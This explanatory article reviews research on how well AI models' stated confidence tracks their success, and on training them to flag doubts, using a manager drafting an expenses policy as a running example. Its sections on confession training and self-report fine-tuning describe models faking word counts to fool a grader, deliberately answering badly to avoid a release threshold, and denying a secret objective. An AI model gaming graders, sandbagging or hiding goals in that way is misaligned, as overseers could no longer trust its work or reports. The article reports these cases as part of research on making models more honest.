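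For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch did. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant on its own. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident and draws attention away from what made the task hard.

In one example, an agent was asked to add a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, it put its chance of success at 45% and said the main risk was that the setting needed an exact internal name, which the agent couldn't look up. The reviewer of the finished patch found that the "logic seems sound" and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. Only the early estimate came with something close to a warning, so a manager may do well to ask what could go wrong before she asks for the draft.

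The instruction to look for bugs lowered the reviewers' estimates, but this didn't necessarily help them tell good patches from bad ones. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for those that failed, so its calibration improved but its ability to discriminate did not. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that those reviewers found some real faults, although chance could still explain either difference. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a one-line fix, while the bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave 25%, correctly anticipating the failure.

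The bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 each, about twice the $0.23 for ordinary reviews. They also missed many failures. Of the failed patches, 45% still got a confidence estimate of at least 70%, compared with 72% of them under ordinary review.

The GPT results include a real version of the drafter that always says 60%. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past results and uses it to correct the stated figures. This cut the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. But the curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. A manager could use the corrected figures to estimate how many patches work, but they would help very little in identifying which ones.

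These three models now have successors, which could look better calibrated simply by succeeding more often, without being any better at judging their own work. Suppose a reviewer always gives a patch a 74% chance of success. If the patches' success rate rises from 35% to 74%, the overconfidence disappears, but the reviewer's estimates still don't help identify the failures. Task difficulty also explains some of the contrast with the question sets. Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.14 on the multiple-choice questions, where it was right three-quarters of the time, and 0.37 when reviewing patches, about three-quarters of which failed.

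### Confidence before and during the work

In an earlier programming study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut had models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weaker Claude models to the stronger ones, but showed no such trend in the other two families.

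They also tested whether estimates improve as the work proceeds. On 499 larger software tasks, they asked ten models or model settings for a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten were clearly better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing than after their first step.

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell instead. When a second agent read the record of the unfinished work, the average estimated chance of success for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below the true success rate of 27%. The two studies used different tasks and models, and Kaddour's prompt told the agent to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. Confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed,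 so the drop was little help in predicting the result.

The reasoning models did no better than the others on Barkan and colleagues' larger tasks, though they did better on the life-expectancy questions. Reasoning may help a model more in estimating the answer to a self-contained question than in foreseeing problems in a long piece of work.

### When the model rates its own answer

In the February study, the agent that gave the estimate hadn't written the patch. A model that rates a policy it drafted in the same conversation may be more generous. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this with six models that have publicly downloadable weights. They placed the same answer to a multiple-choice question in either the model's side of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer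 was to be correct.

On average, the models' stated confidence in an answer was 18 percentage points higher when it appeared as their own. When they chose from a scale of words from "very low" to "very high", the difference was equivalent to 27 points. In a smaller test with GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points. The effect also appeared, usually more weakly, on arithmetic problems and on questions without a list of options.

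The researchers had each model rate its confidence in each of four options. Only one could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the totals averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. When they appeared as the user's, the totals were still between 135% and 243%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for a confidence figure. The manager could do this by pasting the policy into a new conversation. This improved calibration in the experiment, but three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so lowering every figure by the same amount would also have improved it. The figure she gets will probably be less inflated, but it may not be any better at distinguishing wrong drafts from right ones.

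Kaddour and colleagues got mixed results when they compared reviews of a model's own patches with reviews of another model's. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT solved more of the tasks, so Gemini's preference may have been partly justified. Sanz-Guerrero's design avoids this problem because the answer is the same in both conditions.

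A second opinion from another company's model may not help much either. In the February study, the three models' estimates before the work were all on the same side of 50% for 87 of the 100 tasks. Only 13% of those unanimous predictions were right.

### Using the figure to decide what to check

Many plans for supervising AI systems have a person review the cases in which the system reports low confidence. This saves work only if the system tends to report lower confidence when it is wrong. In one small study of 2,004 decisions by two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stated confidence was a useful guide to correctness on sets of structured questions but of little value on software tasks. The study's exact numbers may not apply to other models, but the contrast is consistent with the larger studies.

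*Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* combined human and AI judgments on 1,886 cases that included factual questions, long documents and deception detection. The combination was right in 69.3% of cases, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. There was little room for improvement because people were right where the AI was wrong in only 8.9% of cases. The paper also attributes the small gain to the limits of using confidence to decide which cases should go to a person.

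A model writing a draft could use its confidence to decide when to stop and ask. Barkan and colleagues tested a similar decision by offering models nine programming contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model would therefore break even on average if it accepted every contract, and also if it declined them all.

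GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and made almost no money. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and made a growing profit, although it got no better at telling which ones it would succeed at. Turning down contracts at random would have earned it nothing, so the profit must have come from an ability it already had but had been too optimistic to use. All the models remained overconfident after seeing themselves fail half the time. Most of their decisions made sense given the probabilities they stated, so overconfidence was their main problem.

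### Forecasts that were too cautious

Models can also be less confident than they should be. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of the multiple-choice test. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes cases from FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents. Expert forecasters there examined 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent based on Opus 4.6.

The agent had to predict whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It multiplied the primary turnout of 1.1 million by 1.22, the usual ratio between the two elections, and got 1.34 million. Then it called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and put the chance at 25%. More than 2 million people voted. In another case, it described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution and gave this an 8% chance. The council adopted one that way.

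These cases can't show that the agent was underconfident overall. Even when a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, one in ten of them will happen, and a review of its worst forecasts will pick those out. One of the four cases Schwarz presents was overconfident, since the agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall, and it didn't. The results on easy question sets are stronger evidence that underconfidence exists.

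In the election forecast, the agent's figure of 25% didn't match the calculation printed above it, so someone who read only the figure would have missed the agent's own evidence that the threshold was within reach. A manager who gets a low figure for her policy should likewise look for the reason, which may be a real gap in her note or just the model's tendency to give low figures.

### Where the number comes from

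A model generates its stated confidence figure as text, just as it generates the policy, so the figure does not necessarily reflect an internal measure of accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such a measure in three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, much smaller than the models behind current drafters.

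They recorded the models' activations, the numbers inside a model that change as it processes text. They also had each model answer every question 50 times and counted how often it was right. They then looked for a weighted sum of the activations that predicted this success rate. In Qwen2.5-7B, one such sum had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. The activations therefore contained a fairly good estimate of how likely the model was to be right.

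A different weighted sum predicted the model's stated confidence. The researchers compared the two sets of weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity was below 0.04 in every layer, so the internal signal that tracked accuracy was almost entirely separate from the one that tracked stated confidence.

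The result also depended on what the model was asked for. When Miao and Ungar asked only for a confidence figure, the patterns associated with high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When they asked for both a figure and a solution in one prompt, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They suggest that the model treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a sign of success. This is a reason to ask for confidence in a separate request, but only if the result also holds for larger models, which they didn't test.

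To test whether the internal estimate was usable, the researchers adjusted each model's activations until its stated confidence matched the estimate. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral 7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5-7B. The manager can't do the same with a commercial drafter, because she has no access to its activations.

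The confidence figures a model usually states also limit what it can express. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per mathematics question from three small open-weight models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Fewer than 5% of the stated figures were below 50%, and most fell on a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong. They call this initial distribution the "confidence prior". Further training that rewarded accurate figures lowered one model's ECE but didn't improve its AUROC, because the model rarely produced the low figures it needed to learn to use.

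Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models' rounding. Among models that didn't reason at length, 91% of life expectancy figures were multiples of five. If a drafter gives one policy 90% and another 95%, the manager shouldn't assume the difference reflects anything about the policies.

### The right reading and the right work

All of these tests ask whether an answer or a patch is correct. With an unclear note, the drafter must also choose the right reading. If every draft based on a wrong reading counts as wrong, then

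chance of a right draft = chance of the right reading × chance of doing the work correctly on that reading

In the data-science tasks with the columns val_1 and val_2, an agent that picked one had about a 50% chance of being right. If it then had a 95% chance of building the model correctly, its chance of delivering what the user wanted was 0.5 × 0.95, or about 47.5%.

An agent that never noticed the second column would report 95% confidence. That might be a good estimate of the chance that its code works, but it is twice the true chance that the user gets the right result.

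Even a perfectly calibrated drafter would report 47.5% for both of these jobs:

| | Right reading | Right work on that reading | Right draft | After the manager clears up the note | After someone corrects every error in the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear note, easy work | 50% | 95% | 47.5% | 95% | 50% |
| Clear note, hard work | 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 50% | 95% |

A minute of the manager's time doubles the chance of success in one job and barely changes it in the other, and she can't tell from the 47.5% figure which job she has.

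Several open decisions quickly lower the chance that the whole draft is right, even when the drafter is fairly sure of each. Suppose the drafter has a 90% chance of being right about contractors, 70% about travel time and 60% about the £25 limit. If these are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38%. If the drafter then has a 95% chance of writing the policy correctly, the chance of a right draft is about 36%.

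Correcting the figures against past results wouldn't solve this. Suppose half of the manager's 100 notes are clear and half contain one open decision with two equally likely readings. A drafter that gets 95% of drafts right when it picks the right reading, and reports 95% every time, will get about 71 drafts right. She could learn to read its "95%" as 71%, and the figures would then be well calibrated, but they would still be the same for clear and unclear notes.

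Some evidence suggests that ambiguity makes confidence less reliable in general. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite MAQA, an earlier benchmark whose questions have several valid answers, as a sign that uncertainty estimates can get worse in such cases. The manager's note is a slightly different case, because she may accept only one of the possible readings.

The manager will learn more by asking about each decision separately, for example "How likely is it that I meant to include contractors?" Some models improved with Matsnev's separate rating of the request, which supports this approach. But she can ask about contractors only if she has thought of them. If she instead asks how sure the drafter is that it understood her note, it will probably give another high figure if it has identified only one meaning of "staff".

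## Training models to report their doubts

The manager can change only what she asks the drafter, but the drafter's developer can also change how readily it admits doubt by changing what its training rewards.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests or another language model. If it gives full marks for a finished expenses policy and none for a question about contractors, training doesn't encourage the model to ask the question.

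### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether a patch solves a software problem. An agent that asks a question instead of submitting a patch gets zero, the same as an agent whose patch fails.

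*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's article about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence threshold *t* in its instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then answering has an expected score of

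*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p*, the chance that the answer is right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point. Scored this way, o4-mini's results would total −51 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini's −4, though neither model answered under such a rule.

A drafter has an option that this argument leaves out, because it can guess and attach a warning. Suppose its £25 limit has a 60% chance of matching the figure that the grader expects. The table gives the drafter's average score under three invented grading rules:

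- The simple rule gives 1 point for a right draft and 0 for a wrong one.
- The tidy rule does the same but takes off 0.1 if the draft comes with a warning.
- The cautious rule gives 1 point for a right draft, takes off 2 for a wrong guess without a warning or 0.5 for a wrong guess with one, and charges 0.1 for each warning.

A question without a draft scores 0 under all three.

| What the drafter does | Simple rule | Tidy rule | Cautious rule |
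|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses silently | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Guesses and adds a warning | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Asks and delivers nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the simple rule, a model scores better by guessing than by asking, but adding a warning doesn't lower its score. Right-or-wrong grading is therefore a better explanation for why agents rarely stop to ask than for why their finished drafts contain so few warnings. If grading even slightly favours confident prose, as in the tidy rule, a model scores best by leaving warnings out. Su and Cardie suspected something similar when models recognised ambiguous questions but answered them anyway.

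Under the cautious rule, a warning is worthwhile whenever the guess has more than about a 7% chance of being wrong. Without the 0.1 penalty on warnings, the drafter would do best by warning about everything.

A grader can apply such a rule only if it can identify which decisions were open. Kalai and colleagues exclude this problem from their theory. In their example, a user asks a question about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. A grader that sees only the question and the answer can't detect the mistake.

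### Rewarding an accurate confidence figure

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how right-or-wrong rewards affect stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions that required facts from two paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, one or both paragraphs were missing.

They compared the ordinary reward with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model also states a confidence *q*. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

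*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The part in brackets is the Brier penalty. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and honestly reporting that chance. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model reports 60% and 0.27 if it reports 90%.

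Some penalties for bad confidence figures would fail. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest 50% answer would get 0.5 for correctness on average and lose 0.69 for uncertainty, for a net score of −0.19. The model could score 0 by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

| | Right (%) | ECE | AUROC | Right on other question sets (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
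| Ordinary reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the ordinary reward, the model's calibration error equalled its error rate, and its AUROC was no better than chance. A model that always stated 100% confidence would produce the same figures. The model trained with RLCR had nearly the same accuracy on the training task, and its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones, even on question sets it hadn't trained on.

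RLCR improves the model's stated confidence, but its reward doesn't require the model to identify what information is missing. A drafter trained this way might report 36% confidence in the expenses policy instead of 95% and still not mention contractors. Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on questions with known answers, not on open decisions in drafts.

### When the training goes wrong

RLCR failed to improve AUROC in the study by Wang and colleagues, whose model, Qwen3-8B, reported only a few different confidence levels, all of them high. They show that the size of each adjustment in reinforcement learning depends on how often the model produces the confidence level being adjusted. If a model gives "30%" once in a thousand answers, training has little opportunity to make that figure more common.

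After this training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This result may differ from Damani's because of the starting model. Qwen3-8B had already learned to reason at length, while Damani and colleagues started with a model that had not been trained to do so. The questions also differed.

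To remedy this, Wang and colleagues first teach the model a wider range of confidence figures. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result. If the model solved a question 60% of the time, a right response got a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. They then selected equal numbers of responses for each target. Across 16 benchmarks, this preparation improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports the same clustering after calibration training but argues that changing the reward can't remove it as long as the model writes its confidence as text.

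A smaller experiment shows how badly training can go when the examples are poorly chosen. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, by training it on example responses. Cacioli asked the model each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and turned its success rate on each question into a confidence target, from 5% for no right answers to 95% for ten.

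Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only the 1,107 questions for which the model's most common answer was right. This was meant to avoid teaching the model wrong answers, but it also removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and accuracy from 57% to 50%. Under the plan, the project should have stopped there.

Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.77, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.50. But the retrained model gave almost only two figures, 5% and 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it gave 5% and 77% of the time when it gave 95%, so the figures were good at separating right answers from wrong ones but poorly calibrated. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. This second attempt wasn't part of the registered plan, and Cacioli calls it exploratory and in need of replication.

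The failure suggests how training on drafts could go wrong. If developers trained a drafter only on clear notes with complete policies, the training data would contain no examples of when to warn. The failure doesn't refute RLCR, which uses a different method on a larger model.

### A separate report after the answer

A confidence figure can't tell the manager which decisions were open, but a written report could. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write one. It works in four steps:

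1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and other qualities.
2. The software sends the model a message asking for a "confession".
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed and assesses whether it followed each one. It also lists any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.
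4. A separate grading model scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

The last part of the confession is close to a list of warnings. For the expenses policy, one warning could be that the note doesn't make clear whether "staff" includes contractors.

In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the word-count requirement.

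Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that an honest confession should earn more reward than a second deception. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training will then favour fooling the grader. The model would also have a 50% chance of fooling the confession's grader, but it can easily show how it cheated, and that grader can easily check the admission. If the grader accepts honest admissions more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more reward than lying.

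OpenAI tested this with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. As training continued, the model got better at fooling the grader with false word counts in its answers. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but they still became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly every failure.

OpenAI also used tests designed to provoke the model into cheating, inventing facts, breaking instructions or scheming (secretly pursuing a different goal). On average across these tests, the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess 4.4% of the time.

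The 4.4% appears to be a share of all responses, not of the failures, so the share of failures the model confessed to depends on how often it failed. If it broke its instructions in half of the responses, it confessed to about 91% of the failures, but if it broke them in a tenth, it confessed to about 56%. The manager therefore can't work out from the 4.4% alone what share of problems a confession would reveal.

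### What a model cannot confess

According to OpenAI, almost all the missing confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate deception, but the manager needs help with ambiguous instructions. If the drafter took "staff" to mean employees and never considered contractors, it has no doubt to report.

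Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the confession may omit "unknown-unknowns", problems that its developers didn't think to ask about, because it has a fixed structure. They suggest that a model's written reasoning may be better at revealing these problems.

Confession training mainly makes a model more likely to report problems it has noticed. It might also help the model notice more of them, because it has to go through its instructions again after answering, but OpenAI's two articles don't measure this. They report whether confessions mentioned a particular kind of misbehaviour, not how many ambiguities and judgement calls they listed. The experiments therefore don't show what share of the open decisions in a draft a model would flag, or how often it would give false warnings.

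Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Another model judged whether each confession presented the misbehaviour as a broken instruction, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed uncertainty about it, ignored it or denied it. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit breaking an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. Training changed little when the model had not misbehaved.

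If a model's confessions improve with training, it may have learned to check its answer more thoroughly or to write longer reports that mention more possible faults, rather than to be more honest. Tests that provoke misbehaviour don't necessarily give a model a reason to hide it afterwards, and training can't correct a lie that the model wouldn't have told. A stronger test of honesty would use situations in which the model lies in its confession before training.

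The model probably didn't just learn to please one grader, because the judge in the comparison looked for a specific misbehaviour in each test, and the tests differed from the training tasks. The experiment with false word counts also comes closer to a real incentive to cheat, since the model was learning to cheat while it was being trained to confess. But measuring how much the confession reward contributed would require a control model trained to cheat in the same way without any confession training.

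Thoroughness would help the manager even if honesty hadn't changed. But an admission can still be incomplete. In one test, the model had a reason to answer badly because, according to its instructions, a score above 50% would prevent its release. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. A drafter could similarly report a £25 limit without saying that it had made the number up.

### Learning to admit mistakes

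In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which did lie before this training, on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model gave a wrong answer in half of them. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly.

The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a secret objective and told it not to reveal it. In one, the model had to book visitors only on American Airlines flights, even though other airlines were much cheaper. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective when asked directly. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model.

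This training worked well only when the model produced the wrong answers itself. When Li and colleagues put wrong answers into the conversation and trained the model only on the admissions, follow-up questions recovered no details on any task. GPT-4.1 could already admit such mistakes almost perfectly, so the training had little dishonesty to correct.

The researchers also used hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. When they trained it to call those answers false, which was accurate but contradicted what it apparently believed, most of the benefit disappeared. Training it to call them true restored much of the benefit. The method therefore seems to teach a model to report what it believes, not to find mistakes it has missed.

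Self-report fine-tuning trains a model to disclose information it already has. The secret objectives were written in the model's instructions, so it didn't have to discover them. Li and colleagues didn't test the method on unclear decisions in drafts.

The training also made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow the developer's instructions when they conflicted with the user's, from 72% of the time before training to 61% afterwards. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the deliberate wrong answers. To avoid such side effects, they tried leaving the original model unchanged and having a fine-tuned copy answer questions about the original's work. The copy revealed less than a fully trained model but much more than the original.

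### Training better questions

Training a model to ask questions comes closer to making it better at noticing what is unclear. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a model with eight billion parameters, to question a user before a coding agent starts work. They first removed information from SWE-bench problems, and the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% on a sample of 700 incomplete versions.

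They used these problems to estimate which missing details mattered most. Error messages came first, followed by details of how to implement the fix, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a firm order. They also compared questions that could be answered from the complete problem description with those that couldn't. Users could answer questions about things they had observed more easily than ones about the program's internal state.

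CLARITI was rewarded for asking questions that were relevant, answerable, varied and not redundant. The agent solved 36.8% of the incomplete problems with CLARITI's questions, about the same as with GPT-5's. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per problem, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. The manager would also benefit from questions chosen this way, since she can easily say whether contractors count but may not know which tax rule applies to their meals.

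However, all 500 problems in this comparison had information missing, so the result doesn't show whether CLARITI would refrain from asking questions when a request is complete. The comparison also used GPT-5 to play the user. GPT-5 had the complete description, while a real user may know more or less than it contains.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards a question according to how much the answer helps the model identify what the user wants. The method measures the probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal before and after the answer. The reward is the change in the logarithm of that probability, adjusted for the length of the goal. Suppose the model gives "£50 per day" a probability of 10% before the manager answers and 80% afterwards. Ignoring the length adjustment, the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1), or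 about 2.1. The reward is about 0 if the question reveals nothing or the model doesn't ask one.

They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to ask questions on behalf of agents that handle shop orders and airline bookings. The table shows its results with one agent:

| Model that asks the questions | Tasks completed (%) | Times it asked per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9 | 4.2 |
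| Trained on a judge's ratings of its questions | 13.2 | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8 | 1.3 |

Rewarding a model for asking questions that a judge considered good led to worse results than asking none. Training on information gain helped, but the model completed only about four more of the 165 test tasks than it did without questions. Across five agents, the success rate rose by 3.7% on average.

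Both methods reward a model for finding a gap and asking about it in one step, so their results can't separate noticing a gap from telling the user about it. Both also depend on a record of what the user wanted. Real notes would lack that record unless someone first wrote down what each manager meant. Neither study had a model finish a document and list the decisions it made along the way. In Deng's system, the questioner steps in only after the agent has used a tool, when the result may reveal that something is missing, but a model that writes "£25" into a policy gets no such result.

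## What a draft with few or no warnings tells its reader

Suppose the expenses policy comes back without any warnings. The manager's note may have been clear, or the drafter may have missed everything unclear in it. To judge which is more likely, the manager needs to know the drafter's recall, which is the share of open decisions it flags.

### Five open decisions and no warnings

Imagine a note with five open decisions and a drafter with a recall of 0.3, which misses each decision with a probability of 0.7. If the misses are independent, the probability that it gives no warnings at all is

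0.7⁵ = 0.168, or about 17%

Misses can also be correlated. For example, the drafter might search the note for gaps 30% of the time and find all five, but otherwise start writing immediately and find none. Its recall is still 0.3, but the probability of no warnings is now 0.7.

The difference matters when the manager reasons backwards from the draft to her note. Suppose she thought beforehand that the note was equally likely to contain five open decisions or none, and that the drafter never gives false warnings. A clear note then always produces a draft without warnings. If the misses are independent, Bayes' rule puts the chance that her note has five open decisions at

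0.168 ÷ (0.168 + 1) ≈ 14%

If the model misses either all of the unclear decisions or none of them, the chance is 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or about 41%, which is not far below the 50% she started with. With a recall of 0.8 and independent misses, the chance would be about 1 in 3,000.

### How many decisions did the drafter miss?

A real note can contain any number of open decisions, so the manager needs a model that allows for this. The numbers below are invented to show how the model works.

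We assume that the number of open decisions in a note follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts that vary around an average. The manager doesn't know the average for this note, because some notes are vaguer than others. She describes her uncertainty about it with a Gamma distribution, a curve over positive numbers with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a* ÷ *b*. The drafter flags each open decision independently with probability *r*, its recall, and gives *f* true warnings.

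It helps to think of *b* as the number of notes she has already examined completely, and of *a* as the number of open decisions she found in them. The drafter has in effect examined a share *r* of another note and found *f* more. Her revised estimate of the average is therefore (*a* + *f*) ÷ (*b* + *r*). The drafter misses a share 1 − *r*, so

expected missed decisions = (1 − *r*)(*a* + *f*) ÷ (*b* + *r*)

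Under the same assumptions, the chance that the drafter missed nothing is [(*b* + *r*) ÷ (*b* + 1)] raised to the power *a* + *f*.

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.5, the manager expects six open decisions before she sees the draft. The results are:

| Recall | True warnings | Expected missed decisions | Chance that the drafter missed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.4 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2.6 | 15% |
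| 0.3 | 6 | 7.9 | under 1% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.1 | 37% |

The draft with no warnings from the drafter with a recall of 0.2 probably contains about three times as many missed decisions as the draft with four warnings from the drafter with a recall of 0.8, even though it looks cleaner. A drafter that finds one gap in five will often find nothing in a vague note. The manager would have expected this drafter to miss 4.8 decisions before the draft arrived, and the absence of warnings lowers that estimate only to 3.4.

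At a fixed recall of 0.3, six warnings imply more missed decisions than no warnings do. A drafter that finds three in ten open decisions and has flagged six was probably working from an unusually vague note, with about 14 open decisions in all. The manager can settle the six, which she would otherwise have overlooked, but the other 7.9 remain. Wen and colleagues found that reports with stated assumptions tended to lose more quality, which fits this pattern.

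The effect depends on how much notes differ in their average number of unclear decisions. If the manager knew that the average for this note was exactly six, the drafter with a recall of 0.3 would miss 4.2 decisions on average, no matter how many it flagged.

### When the manager doesn't know the recall

The comparison between six warnings and none applies to a single drafter whose recall the manager knows, so it doesn't show that a drafter who gives fewer warnings is safer. If she doesn't know the drafter's recall, the number of warnings is also evidence about the drafter.

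Suppose she has a new drafter whose recall is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and her expectations about her notes are the same. If it gives no warnings, there is an 86% chance that its recall is 0.2, and she should expect about 3.0 missed decisions. If it gives six true warnings, there is a 94% chance that its recall is 0.8, and she should expect about 1.9 missed decisions. Six warnings are now a better sign than none, because they are stronger evidence of a good drafter than of a bad note.

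If the two recalls were closer together, the conclusion could reverse. A manager who has never measured her drafter's recall therefore can't be sure whether an extra warning is good or bad news about the decisions the drafter didn't flag.

### False warnings and shared blind spots

Only true warnings count towards *f*. Suppose a drafter with a recall of 0.3 gives six warnings, and the manager finds that her note had already settled four of the points. Then *f* is 2, and the expected number of missed decisions is 4.4 instead of 7.9. So she has to read the warnings before she can conclude anything from their number.

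If a drafter often gives false warnings, a draft with no warnings at all is also suspicious. A drafter that flags 20% of settled decisions will give at least one false warning in about 89% of notes that settle ten. When it suddenly gives none, somebody may have changed its prompt, or the software may have dropped the part of its message that contained the warnings. The manager shouldn't assume that the drafter's old recall still applies.

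Shared blind spots are a bigger problem for the formula, which assumes that a drafter is equally likely to flag every open decision. Suppose that half of the six expected open decisions are missing figures, such as the receipt limit, and half concern scope, such as who counts as staff. The drafter flags 60% of the missing figures and never flags scope, so its average recall is still 0.3. If it gives no warnings, the expected number of missing figures falls from three to about 0.5, but the expected number of open scope decisions stays at three because the drafter never flags them. The total is 3.5, compared with 2.6 for a drafter that flags 30% of each kind.

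In the earlier extreme case, where the drafter finds either all of the open decisions or none, the manager learns almost nothing from a draft without warnings. The expected number of open decisions falls only from 6 to 5.9.

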